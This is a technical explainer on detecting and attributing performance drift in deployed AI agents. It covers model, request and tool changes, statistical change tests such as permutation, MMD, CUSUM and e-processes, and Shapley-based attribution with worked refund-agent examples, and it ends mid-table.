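# Monitoring Drift in Deployed AI Agents: Model Behaviour, User Requests and Tools

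## What can change in a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools (search a database, run a program, send an email) until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and look things up. Most of these companies rent the model, which runs on a provider's computers and exchanges text with the company's software over the network. Many of the tools also belong to other firms. So an agent that worked well in April may work worse in July even though its operator, the company that runs it, has changed nothing. Here, drift means a change over time in a deployed system or its surroundings that the operator did not decide on or does not know about.

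Complaints about opaque model updates predate agents. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) wrote that it was unclear when and how OpenAI updated the models behind ChatGPT, and found that the "same" service could behave quite differently a few months apart. Providers now publish more about their versions, but agents have added tools and a lot of software around the model, and both change independently of it.

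### One run, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, outlines a support agent for such cases, with tools that verify the customer's identity, process the refund and send a confirmation. The operator doesn't control the request that starts each run, and the problems customers write about will change from month to month.

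The request goes to the harness, the software around the model. The harness contains the system prompt (the standing instructions), the reasoning settings, the handling of memory and the loop that runs the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this stage for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends its instructions, the tool definitions and the conversation so far to OpenAI's server, which turns them into the prompt that the model receives. The server sets the order of the prompt's first three items and supplies one of them, the system message. An operator who logs everything sent to the provider therefore still does not have the whole prompt. The instructions can also change on the operator's side, because they ship with Codex and an update can bring new ones.

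The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. The output depends on the model's weights (the numbers set during training), on the software and hardware that run the model, and on chance, since the same prompt can produce different outputs.

If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. On every pass, the tool may be missing, require different argument names, time out, or return something different from last week. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for servers to offer tools to language models, and Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools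 during a conversation. When the prompt grows past a set length, Codex has OpenAI's server compact it into a shorter list that includes an encrypted item. The operator cannot read that item and would not see a change in how the server condenses the history.

The loop ends with a message such as "your refund is on its way". Anthropic's guide distinguishes this message from the outcome, which is whether the refund exists in the shop's database. From here on, "success" refers to the outcome.

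### Model, requests, tools

The points of change along the run fall on three axes. A model change is a difference in what the model returns for the same input, whether it comes from new weights, serving software or hardware. A request shift is a change in the distribution of tasks that users bring. A tool change is a change in which tools exist, how their developers describe them, what arguments they take, what they do or whether they respond. Performance can then be written as

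V(M, P, T) = E[ s(M, x, T) ], with x drawn from P,

where s(M, x, T) is the probability that a run with model M and tools T succeeds on request x, and P is the distribution of requests. V is the success rate the operator would see over very many runs. Any one of the three can lower it while the other two stand still.

A new version of the model might start putting a friendly sentence before the structured data that the shop's software expects. The software then cannot parse the reply, and the refund fails. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports similar faults from a test of seven Claude models on 25 prompts. Some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrapped its output in extra metadata.

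A shift in requests can lower an agent's overall success rate, V, even when nothing is faulty and the agent handles each kind of request as well as before. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of simple refunds and 60% of disputed ones, and four requests in five are simple. V is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 88%. If a bad batch of kettles raises the share of disputed refunds to half, V falls to 77.5%.

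Tools can also change. The warehouse's developers might rename an argument from "order number" to "order reference", which would make calls in the old form fail. A tool's wording matters even when its function stays the same. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) lists ordinary edits developers make after deployment (renamed parameters, revised descriptions, added examples, longer tool lists) and notes that such details strongly affect which tool a model picks and what arguments it fills in.

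### What a pinned version holds still

An operator's main defence against changes in the model is to use a pinned version, a model name that the provider promises to keep attached to one fixed model. An alias is a name that the provider moves to newer models as they come out. The two can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is pinned, while "claude-sonnet-4-5", which has no date at the end, is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. Google says that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change", and that it changes the model behind a "latest" name with each release, after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four snapshots behind the name "chat-latest" between May 5 and August 6.

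A pinned model's behaviour can still change. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each model name, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text. It warns that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, and calls them the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly. OpenAI repaired GPT-5.4's image encoder on March 13, 2026 without changing the model's name, and told customers that some image tasks might improve and that they did not need to do anything. The repair was probably welcome, but it was still a model change as the term is used here, and an operator who had tuned a prompt around the old bug would have wanted to know the date.

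Guarantees about tools are weaker. MCP clients used to depend on notifications from the server to learn that a tool list had changed, and many clients and servers had trouble keeping open the long-lived connections that these require. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), a proposal since accepted into the protocol, pointed out that clients also could not tell a list that changed daily from one that changed every second. Servers now state how long a client may treat the list as fresh, but this figure is an estimate, and a server may change the list sooner. Both the figure and the notifications cover only the list, so neither will reveal that a tool has begun to return different data if its name and description stay the same.

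### Why the harness needs its own version record

The notation V(M, P, T) has no term for the harness, so it assumes the harness is fixed. That assumption is safe only if somebody has checked it. Anthropic's testing guide points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. An operator who wrote the harness knows when it changed, but one who installed a finished product often does not, because some of these products update themselves.

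An agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, can change often. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source coding harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and that users who notice a decline after an update typically blame the model. To test the harness alone, they ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks with the same model. The share of bugs fixed showed no statistically significant improvement, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens (the pieces of text by which providers bill) and tool calls. An operator who looked only at the bill could easily have concluded that the model had started producing longer responses.

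A change in reasoning settings can also make it look as if the model itself has changed. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* found in a 2026 comparison that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to "xHigh" increased the average number of tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4, with the same weights and harness. If the harness doesn't specify a reasoning effort, the provider's default applies, which is medium for GPT-5.5. In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, thought the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company had instead changed the reasoning default, the handling of history and the system prompt.

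The harness does not explain every change in an agent's behaviour. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares swapping the harness with rerunning the same one. On a set of hard tasks, each changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Some pairings of model and harness differed in pass rate, but the direction of the difference depended on the model. Together with the Qwen Code result, this suggests that harness changes affect cost and working style more consistently than success. Operators still need a version record to tell the effects of a harness update from those of a model change, or either from ordinary variation between runs.

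Stored memory and retrieved documents can also change. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that biased memories worsened tool use in every model tested, and *RADE* (2026) counts document indexes among the parts of a system that change repeatedly. Loss of focus within one long conversation is a different problem, since it can occur when nothing in the system has changed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes over-long context from tool changes and outdated memory.

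### Covariate shift and concept drift

Machine learning had names for some of these changes before there were agents. They describe what happens when an engineer trains a model on past pairs of inputs x and right answers y, and the live data then differ from those pairs. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write this in *Failing Loudly* as q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x), where p is the distribution of the old data and q is that of the new. Under concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, so q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) similarly describes drift as inputs that diverge from the training data or task requirements that subtly shift, and gives changing clinical guidelines as an example.

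A request shift is mostly covariate shift. Concept drift fits the three axes less neatly, because the standard of success inside V can change while M, P and T stay the same. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, for example, the same request now needs a different answer. An agent that looks up the policy with a tool may still answer correctly, but one with the old period written into its instructions will go on granting refunds it should refuse. The two older terms describe changes around a model that stays as its owner trained it, so neither covers model or tool changes.

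### Has anything changed, did it matter, and why?

Worse results alone don't show what has changed in a deployed agent. In a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a user describes sending batches of 33 one-second audio clips to a Gemini model for scoring. The answers became less consistent over a few days, although the settings had been the same since April 15, and the user asks whether Google replaced the model behind the name. The suspicion is reasonable, but the clips may also have changed, since the user describes them only as "the same kind of audio".

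Rabanser and colleagues distinguish detecting a shift from determining whether it is harmful. Distributions shift constantly in practice, and the change is often benign. Detecting a shift in the inputs requires only the old and new inputs. Determining whether it hurts performance requires correct answers for at least some of the new inputs, so they suggest labelling the examples most typical of the new data and checking the model on those. Neither step identifies the cause. Chishti and colleagues point out that new weights, a revised safety policy, a change in the serving system and randomness are hard to tell apart from outside. This problem affects their own best example, in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They take this as a sign of a silent infrastructure change, but with three to five runs per prompt, it could have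 been chance.

Besides pinning the version, operators can keep a fixed test set, which is a set of tasks they run repeatedly without changing it, so that differences in results cannot come from the tasks. If the forum user had saved the April clips and their scores, running the clips again would have helped considerably in finding an answer. Anthropic recommends that such a regression set have a pass rate near 100%, so that a decline signals that something has broken. Where no simple check can score the work, operators use a judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Judges are flexible, but Anthropic cautions that their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. A judge on a hosted model can also drift, which changes the scores even if the agent has stayed the same.

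The remaining instrument is the trace, the stored record of one run's request, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. Chishti and colleagues advise logging the model's identifier and the time with each test, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues want researchers to report the harness version as well. The trace should also include the tool definitions as the harness sent them, since a server may have replaced them by the time anyone investigates.

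## Statistical tests for a change over time

The forum user with the audio clips had scores from before and after the suspected change, but any two batches of scores differ a little by chance. In statistics, the two-sample problem is to decide whether two batches differ by more than chance would explain. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) define it in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* as deciding whether distributions p and q differ, given observations X from p and Y from q. For an agent, an observation can be anything in a trace, such as the length of a reply, the number of tool calls, or the log-probabilities of words, which some providers return with the text.

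A test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, p = q. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. The operator caps the probability of a false alarm at a level α, usually 5%. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size.

### Comparing two batches of runs

The permutation test needs the fewest assumptions. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, trace it to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935. If nothing changed between April and July, the labels "April" and "July" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often produce a difference as large as the one observed.

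Suppose the shop's refund agent made 4, 5, 6 and 8 tool calls in four April runs and 7, 9, 10 and 11 in four July runs. The averages are 5.75 and 9.25. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight runs "July", and in 4 of them the averages differ by at least 3.5 in either direction. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed, is 4/70, or 5.7%. The number of tool calls rose by more than half, but the rise is not quite significant at the usual 5% level because there are only eight runs.

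Larger batches have too many possible labellings to list, so a program draws m random shuffles and counts the number b that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), where the added 1 counts the real labelling. Many programs omit the added 1 and can then return a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, where about 30 would get a p-value of zero even if no gene differed. An operator who tracks thousands of features of an agent's output would have the same problem.

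*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that the permutation test controls false alarms at any sample size. The observations must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information if nothing has changed. Ten runs from one customer's long conversation break this condition, so the program should then shuffle whole conversations rather than single runs.

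Averages miss changes in spread or shape. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) picks these up by comparing the outputs in pairs. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how alike two outputs are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two independent April outputs, and y and y′ are two from July. The formula compares similarity within each batch with similarity between batches. A very crude kernel equals 1 if two runs start with the same tool and 0 otherwise. If 70% of April runs start by looking up the order and 30% by searching the refund policy, two April runs match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If July runs split evenly between the two, two July runs match with probability 0.50, and so do an April run and a July run. MMD² is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be 0 if the split had stayed the same. Shuffling the April and July labels shows how large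 a value chance alone would produce.

For text, a program usually converts each reply into a list of numbers and applies a smoother kernel. Gretton and colleagues show that with some kernels, including the common Gaussian one, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, however, MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if they differ in other ways. The Gaussian kernel's guarantee applies only to the lists of numbers, so MMD will still miss any change in the text that is lost in the conversion.

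In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) train a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones, which avoids having to choose a kernel. They label the old outputs 0 and the new ones 1, shuffle them, set some aside for testing, train the classifier on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the test outputs. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on n test outputs is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 400 test outputs the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 56%, their power formula gives a 78% chance of detecting the change.

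Outputs used to train the classifier can't be used for testing, so a complex classifier, which needs more training data, can reduce the test's power. But the operator can read the replies that the classifier sorted most confidently and see what has changed. A simpler method is to test one feature at a time. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) does this with features such as sentiment and vocabulary, and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With 20 features, the threshold for each test falls from 5% to 0.25%.

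All of these tests detect any difference, including harmless ones. If a model update adds "Certainly!" to every reply, a classifier will distinguish old replies from new ones almost perfectly, even if the agent handles refunds as well as before. To learn whether the agent has got worse, an operator has to compare success rates, which takes more runs than most people expect.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

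Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of tasks needed to detect a difference δ between two success rates. In short form it is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the difference on a single task, z₁ depends on the false-alarm level and z₂ on the power. For a two-sided test at 5% with 80% power, z₁ + z₂ is 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, and its square is 7.85.

Suppose the refund agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. If the April and July tasks are different, the two variances add, so v = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.337. Then n = 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.03², or about 2,900 tasks in each period.

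If the operator instead runs the same tasks in both periods, and 9% of them change outcome (6% from success to failure and 3% the other way), then most tasks contribute a difference of zero. This lowers v to 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.089, so about 780 tasks are enough. Pairing helps because some tasks are hard in both April and July, and running the same tasks in both periods cancels the noise that differences in difficulty would otherwise add.

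The more repeatable the outcomes are, the more pairing reduces the number of tasks needed. If a task's July outcome were independent of its April outcome, about 34% of tasks would change outcome and pairing would give no reduction. The harness comparison described earlier found that plain reruns changed the outcome of a median of 13% of hard tasks. At that rate, the paired test needs about 1,130 tasks.

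Averaging several runs of each task removes part of this noise. In Miller's example of an evaluation with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help little, because the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to make the results look steadier. This changes the behaviour under study, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variance that repeats cannot remove.

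A paired test can detect changes in the model or the tools but not a shift in requests, because running the same tasks twice holds the request distribution P fixed. Live requests differ from month to month, so they can't be paired, and comparing live success before and after a change requires the larger sample.

### Clustered tasks

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, and test sets rarely are. A developer may write six versions of one refund dispute, and an agent that misreads the refund policy will fail all six. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error (the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average):

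SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same cluster. If tasks in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar widens.

The correction for clustering can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. The operator therefore has to measure the effect on each test set. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, two evaluations of a single unchanged model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models do.

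Agent runs made close together in time can also form clusters. A brief outage at a payment supplier may fail every refund attempted in the same hour, even if the tasks differ. One long night of testing in April and another in July could therefore provide little more information than two observations. Spreading the same number of runs over several days makes the error bars more accurate at no extra cost.

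### Testing every day

An operator who monitors an agent will test repeatedly. With 30 independent daily tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, even if nothing changes all month.

People often keep adding data to one running average and check it as they go. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary confidence bound set for a 10% error rate. The false alarm rate stayed within 10% when they checked once, at a sample size chosen in advance, but soon passed 10% when they checked after each new observation.

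The Bonferroni correction would adjust for the month of daily tests by setting the significance level of each test at 0.17%. The paired comparison would then need about 1,570 tasks a day instead of 780. Open-ended monitoring is harder to correct for because the significance level has to keep shrinking with each test. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections lose a lot of statistical power because they don't account for how much successive tests overlap.

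### CUSUM

Engineers met this problem in factories long before there were language models. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects the monitoring of deployed models to change-point detection, citing a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. The aim is to detect a change soon after it happens while keeping false alarms rare. Page's method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

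S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log[ q(x) / p(x) ]), starting from S(0) = 0

Here x is the newest observation, p(x) is its probability under normal conditions, and q(x) is its probability after the change the operator wants to detect. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

The refund agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, and the test is set to detect a fall to 77%. Each failure adds log(0.23/0.20), or 0.140, to the sum, and each success subtracts 0.038. At 80% success, the average step is slightly below zero, so the sum stays near the floor. If success falls to 77%, the average step is slightly above zero and the sum climbs. Because the sum cannot go below the floor, a long period of good performance does not delay detection of a later decline.

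Raising h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. With h = 5, a standard approximation gives nearly 60,000 tasks between false alarms on average and a delay of about 1,500 tasks after the fall. At 100 scored tasks a day, that means one false alarm about every year and a half and a delay of about 15 days. A fall to 70% would trigger the same alarm after roughly 320 tasks.

*Many Steps into One* (2026) cites the classical proofs that, for a given average time between false alarms, no other method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Those proofs assume independent observations and a correct choice of p and q. If the refund agent's success rate falls only to 79%, the average step is still negative and the sum keeps returning to zero, so the alarm could take a very long time. *Many Steps into One* points out that most analyses of CUSUM with wrongly chosen p and q assume that this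 doesn't happen, and cites one that notes the delay can exceed the time between false alarms. An operator who cares about small declines should therefore choose q close to p and accept slower alarms for declines of any size.

The observations' independence is doubtful too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* suggests that a stream of interactions may require tracking the distribution of each observation given the earlier ones. The sum is also only as reliable as the scores in it. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes measuring output quality, often with a judge model, as the most common way to monitor language-model applications for drift. If the judge drifts, the alarm can therefore go off even when nothing else has changed.

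*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies the same CUSUM recursion to the steps inside a single run, adding up how far each step departs from the predictions of a monitor fitted on healthy runs. The method takes about 200 microseconds per step. It catches runs that are going wrong, but does not target slow drift from month to month.

### Anytime-valid tests

A CUSUM that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm sooner or later. An anytime-valid test instead limits the probability of ever raising one, however often the operator looks. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, explain such tests through betting. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at each observation. If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy makes money on average, so the expected wealth E[W(t)]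 never exceeds 1. A wealth process with this property is an e-process. Ville's inequality then gives

P( W(t) ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the operator raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

For the refund agent, the bettor can choose a bet that multiplies their wealth by 0.23/0.20 = 1.15 after each failure and by 0.77/0.80 = 0.9625 after each success. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.15 + 0.8 × 0.9625 = 1, so the bet is fair. CUSUM adds up the logarithms of the same factors but resets the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, which the e-process does not do.

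Because of that difference, the time the wealth takes to reach 20 and raise the alarm depends on when the success rate falls, whereas CUSUM's delay of 1,500 tasks hardly does. If the agent succeeds only 77% of the time from the first task on, the wealth reaches 20 after about 1,100 tasks. If the fall comes after 5,000 healthy tasks, the wealth has typically shrunk to about two millionths by then, and the alarm takes about 6,000 more tasks. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a repair in which the operator starts a new test at every time point and raises the alarm when any one of them rejects. This gives a quicker response but loses the lifetime guarantee. The guarantee is instead of the same type as CUSUM's, with an average time to a false alarm of at least 1/δ if each test has level δ.

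With the method of Richter and colleagues, the operator does not have to specify in advance what kind of change to look for. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how to tell the old model's outputs from the new one's, and a tolerance ε lets the operator ignore changes below a chosen size. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and tested for a change in the toxicity of their outputs. In trials of up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. It detected strongly altered versions after a few hundred samples, and its false alarm rate was below 5%. Because the test compares the two models prompt by prompt, a company that rents its model has to save the old model's outputs in advance, in case that model is withdrawn.

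### Alarms only for harmful changes

Requests shift all the time, and staff would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance. They compute an upper confidence bound U on the error rate from a sample taken before deployment, and a lower bound L(t), valid at all times at once, on the error rate since then. The alarm goes off when L(t) > U + tolerance. In one of their experiments, a network read handwritten digits that they had distorted in several ways. Only moving the digits within the image consistently harmed performance, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, so an operator could not have reliably judged the harm by how different the inputs looked.

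This requires correct answers for live cases, which cost money. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels from another model. The method uses the true labels to estimate the bias in the model's labels and subtracts it, so the guarantee holds however poor the labelling model is, although a poor one delays the alarm.

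They tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200. The average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500, or about 530 with true labels alone. With GPT-4.1, a stronger labelling model, it came at about 450. These delays are long, even though the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history, which dilutes new failures with old successes.

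Other designs are faster or cheaper, but each has drawbacks. *WATCH* (2025) tracks whether new data still fit the pattern of the old after allowing for mild shifts in the inputs, and argues that methods that track the error rate directly tend to be slower. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) needs no true labels. Zhang and colleagues object that label-free methods depend on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to check. In their image experiment, a label-free monitor of a different design from the 2024 paper's never raised an alarm. When the operator can look up an agent's outcomes, such as whether a refund exists in the database, steadily collecting a small number of true labels seems the better choice.

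### Null tests and equivalence bounds

Every threshold above depends on assumptions about noise, which an operator can check by comparing the system with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this a null test. Kaplan had each of 40 model configurations answer the same questions twice. The true difference was zero, so about 5% of the 95% confidence intervals should have excluded zero. On questions about self-interest, 2 of the 40 (5%) did. If 10 had, the error bars would have been too narrow, perhaps because they ignored clustering.

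A null test measures only the noise present while it runs. Kaplan also found that readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so two samples taken minutes apart on one machine would understate the noise in a comparison between April and July. The operator of a hosted agent should repeat the null test on different days and, if possible, at different hours.

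A result of "no significant change" should be reported with the size of change that the test can rule out. Suppose the operator reruns 780 paired tasks, finds a fall of 1 point, and again sees 9% of outcomes change. The standard error is about 1.07 points, so the fall is well within chance, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.8. Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains this interval, which here is ±2.8 points. (The interval is 90% because the test must rule out both a larger fall and a larger rise, each at the 5% level.) The operator can rule out a fall of 5 points but not one of 2.5, so the test set is too small if a fall of 2.5 points would matter to the shop.

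## Dividing a fall in performance among three causes

Suppose the tests have shown that the fall in performance is real. The shop's refund agent succeeded on 80% of requests in April and 62% in July. Between those months, the provider released a new model, customers began to ask for different things, and the warehouse updated its tools. The shop wants to know how many of the 18 lost percentage points each change caused. This question has a single answer only if each change has the same effect regardless of the others.

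### Eight combinations of old and new

Model, requests and tools can each be old or new, which makes eight combinations. An operator normally sees only the all-old one and the all-new one. Here are invented success rates for all eight:

| Model | Requests | Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | old | 80% |
| new | old | old | 78% |
| old | new | old | 76% |
| old | old | new | 77% |
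| new | new | old | 74% |
| new | old | new | 68% |
| old | new | new | 72% |
| new | new | new | 62% |

Suppose an engineer starts with the April system and changes one part at a time. The new model alone lowers performance by 2 points, the new requests by 4 and the new tools by 3, for a total of 9 points, half of the fall. A colleague starts with the July system and restores one part at a time. The old model alone raises performance by 10 points, the old requests by 6 and the old tools by 12, for a total of 28 points, more than the 18-point fall. Neither has made a mistake. Their results differ because the first engineer measured each change with the other two parts as they were in April, and the second with them as they were in July.

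The sums differ because of interaction, the part of a joint effect that remains after subtracting the effects of each change made alone. The new model alone lowers performance by 2 points and the new tools alone by 3, but together they lower it by 12 (from 80% to 68%), so their interaction accounts for 7 points. Perhaps the new model writes dates in a style that the old tools accepted and the new ones reject. The new requests and new tools have an interaction of 1 point, the new model and new requests have none, and one more point is lost only when all three are new. Adding these interactions to the 9 points from the separate effects gives the full fall of 9 + 7 + 1 + 1 = 18 points.

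Interactions also appear in real measurements. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) tested every pairing of several models and harnesses on long coding tasks. In 6 of 9 comparisons, switching the harness reversed which of two models scored higher, so no single number could describe the effect of the model.

### Shapley shares

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, met the same difficulty in a business setting, where a retailer might ask why its average stock level fell. They replace the old mechanisms behind a number with the new ones in succession and record how far each replacement moves it. The result depends on the order of replacement, and they warn that such an attribution is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". For the refund agent there are six orders, and each gives a different bill, in points lost:

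| Order of replacement | Model | Requests | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| model, requests, tools | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| model, tools, requests | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| requests, model, tools | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| requests, tools, model | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| tools, model, requests | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| tools, requests, model | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| average | 5.8 | 4.8 | 7.3 |

(The first and third orders happen to agree because the new model and the new requests do not interact.) Every row adds up to 18, but the model's part ranges from 2 to 10. The remedy of Budhathoki and colleagues is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It is the average over all orders, which is the bottom row of the table. As a formula, the share of cause j is

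φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of causes, S runs over every set of causes that leaves out j, and v(S) is the number of points lost when only the causes in S are new. For the model, the four sets have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives 2/3 + 2/6 + 9/6 + 10/3 = 5.8.

The Shapley value is called fair because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the whole. Two causes that contribute equally in every combination must get equal shares. A cause that never contributes must get nothing. A cause's share of the sum of two payoffs must equal the sum of its shares of each. The rule therefore divides each interaction equally among the causes that take part in it. The model's 5.8 points consist of the 2 it loses on its own, half of the 7-point interaction with the tools, and a third of the 1-point interaction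 among all three causes.

That equal division is a convention. If the new tools broke a documented format, the shop might reasonably blame the warehouse for all 7 points. The shares also depend on how finely somebody divides the causes. Suppose "tools" covers two tools, and the 7 points disappear if either of them or the model goes back to the old version. Listing the tools separately reduces the model's share of those points from a half to a third, although the agent is the same in both cases.

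A Shapley share does not predict how much performance a repair would recover. In the refund example, the tools' share is 7.3 points, but restoring them gains 12, and restoring the model afterwards gains only 2 more. Ranking causes by their shares can also mislead. Suppose a new model and a new tool version each break the same 10% of tasks, while a request shift separately lowers performance by 4 points. The shares are 5, 5 and 4. Rolling back only the model or only the tools would recover nothing, because the other would still break the same tasks. Teaching the agent to handle the new requests would recover 4 points, so the request shift is the only cause worth fixing by itself, even though its share is the smallest.

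Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply Shapley values to performance directly. One of their cases shows that a cause's share of the loss can point to a useful repair without predicting how much the repair will help. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, using Midwestern hospital records from which they had deliberately removed many older patients, and tested it on Southern records. Their method attributed 29.5% of the loss in accuracy to the age shift. When they added older patients and retrained the model, the loss shrank by 36.6%.

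Sampling error also makes the shares uncertain. If the shop measured each of the eight combinations on a separate set of 1,000 tasks, the 1.5-point difference between the tools' share and the model's share would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Even after 8,000 runs, the shop could not tell whether the tools or the model had lowered performance more. Running the same tasks with both models and both sets of tools would reduce the error, as pairing does in any comparison.

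### Crossed replay

To fill in the table, an operator has to store requests from both periods and run them through every combination of the old and new models and tools. This crossed replay is an example of a factorial design. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) used a factorial design to test all eight on/off combinations of three kinds of tool, with an agent that writes mathematics in the formal language Lean. *MedicalHarness* (2026) crossed models with harnesses on medical tasks and ran each pairing several times. Without repeated runs, an operator cannot tell an interaction from ordinary variation between runs.

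The clearest crossed replay of models and requests comes from image generation. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts, and assigned each person at random to a version of OpenAI's image generator. Afterwards they ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on the newer DALL-E 3, and the other way round. They scored every prompt by how similar its pictures were to the target, averaging over ten pictures:

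| | On DALL-E 2 | On DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | baseline | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

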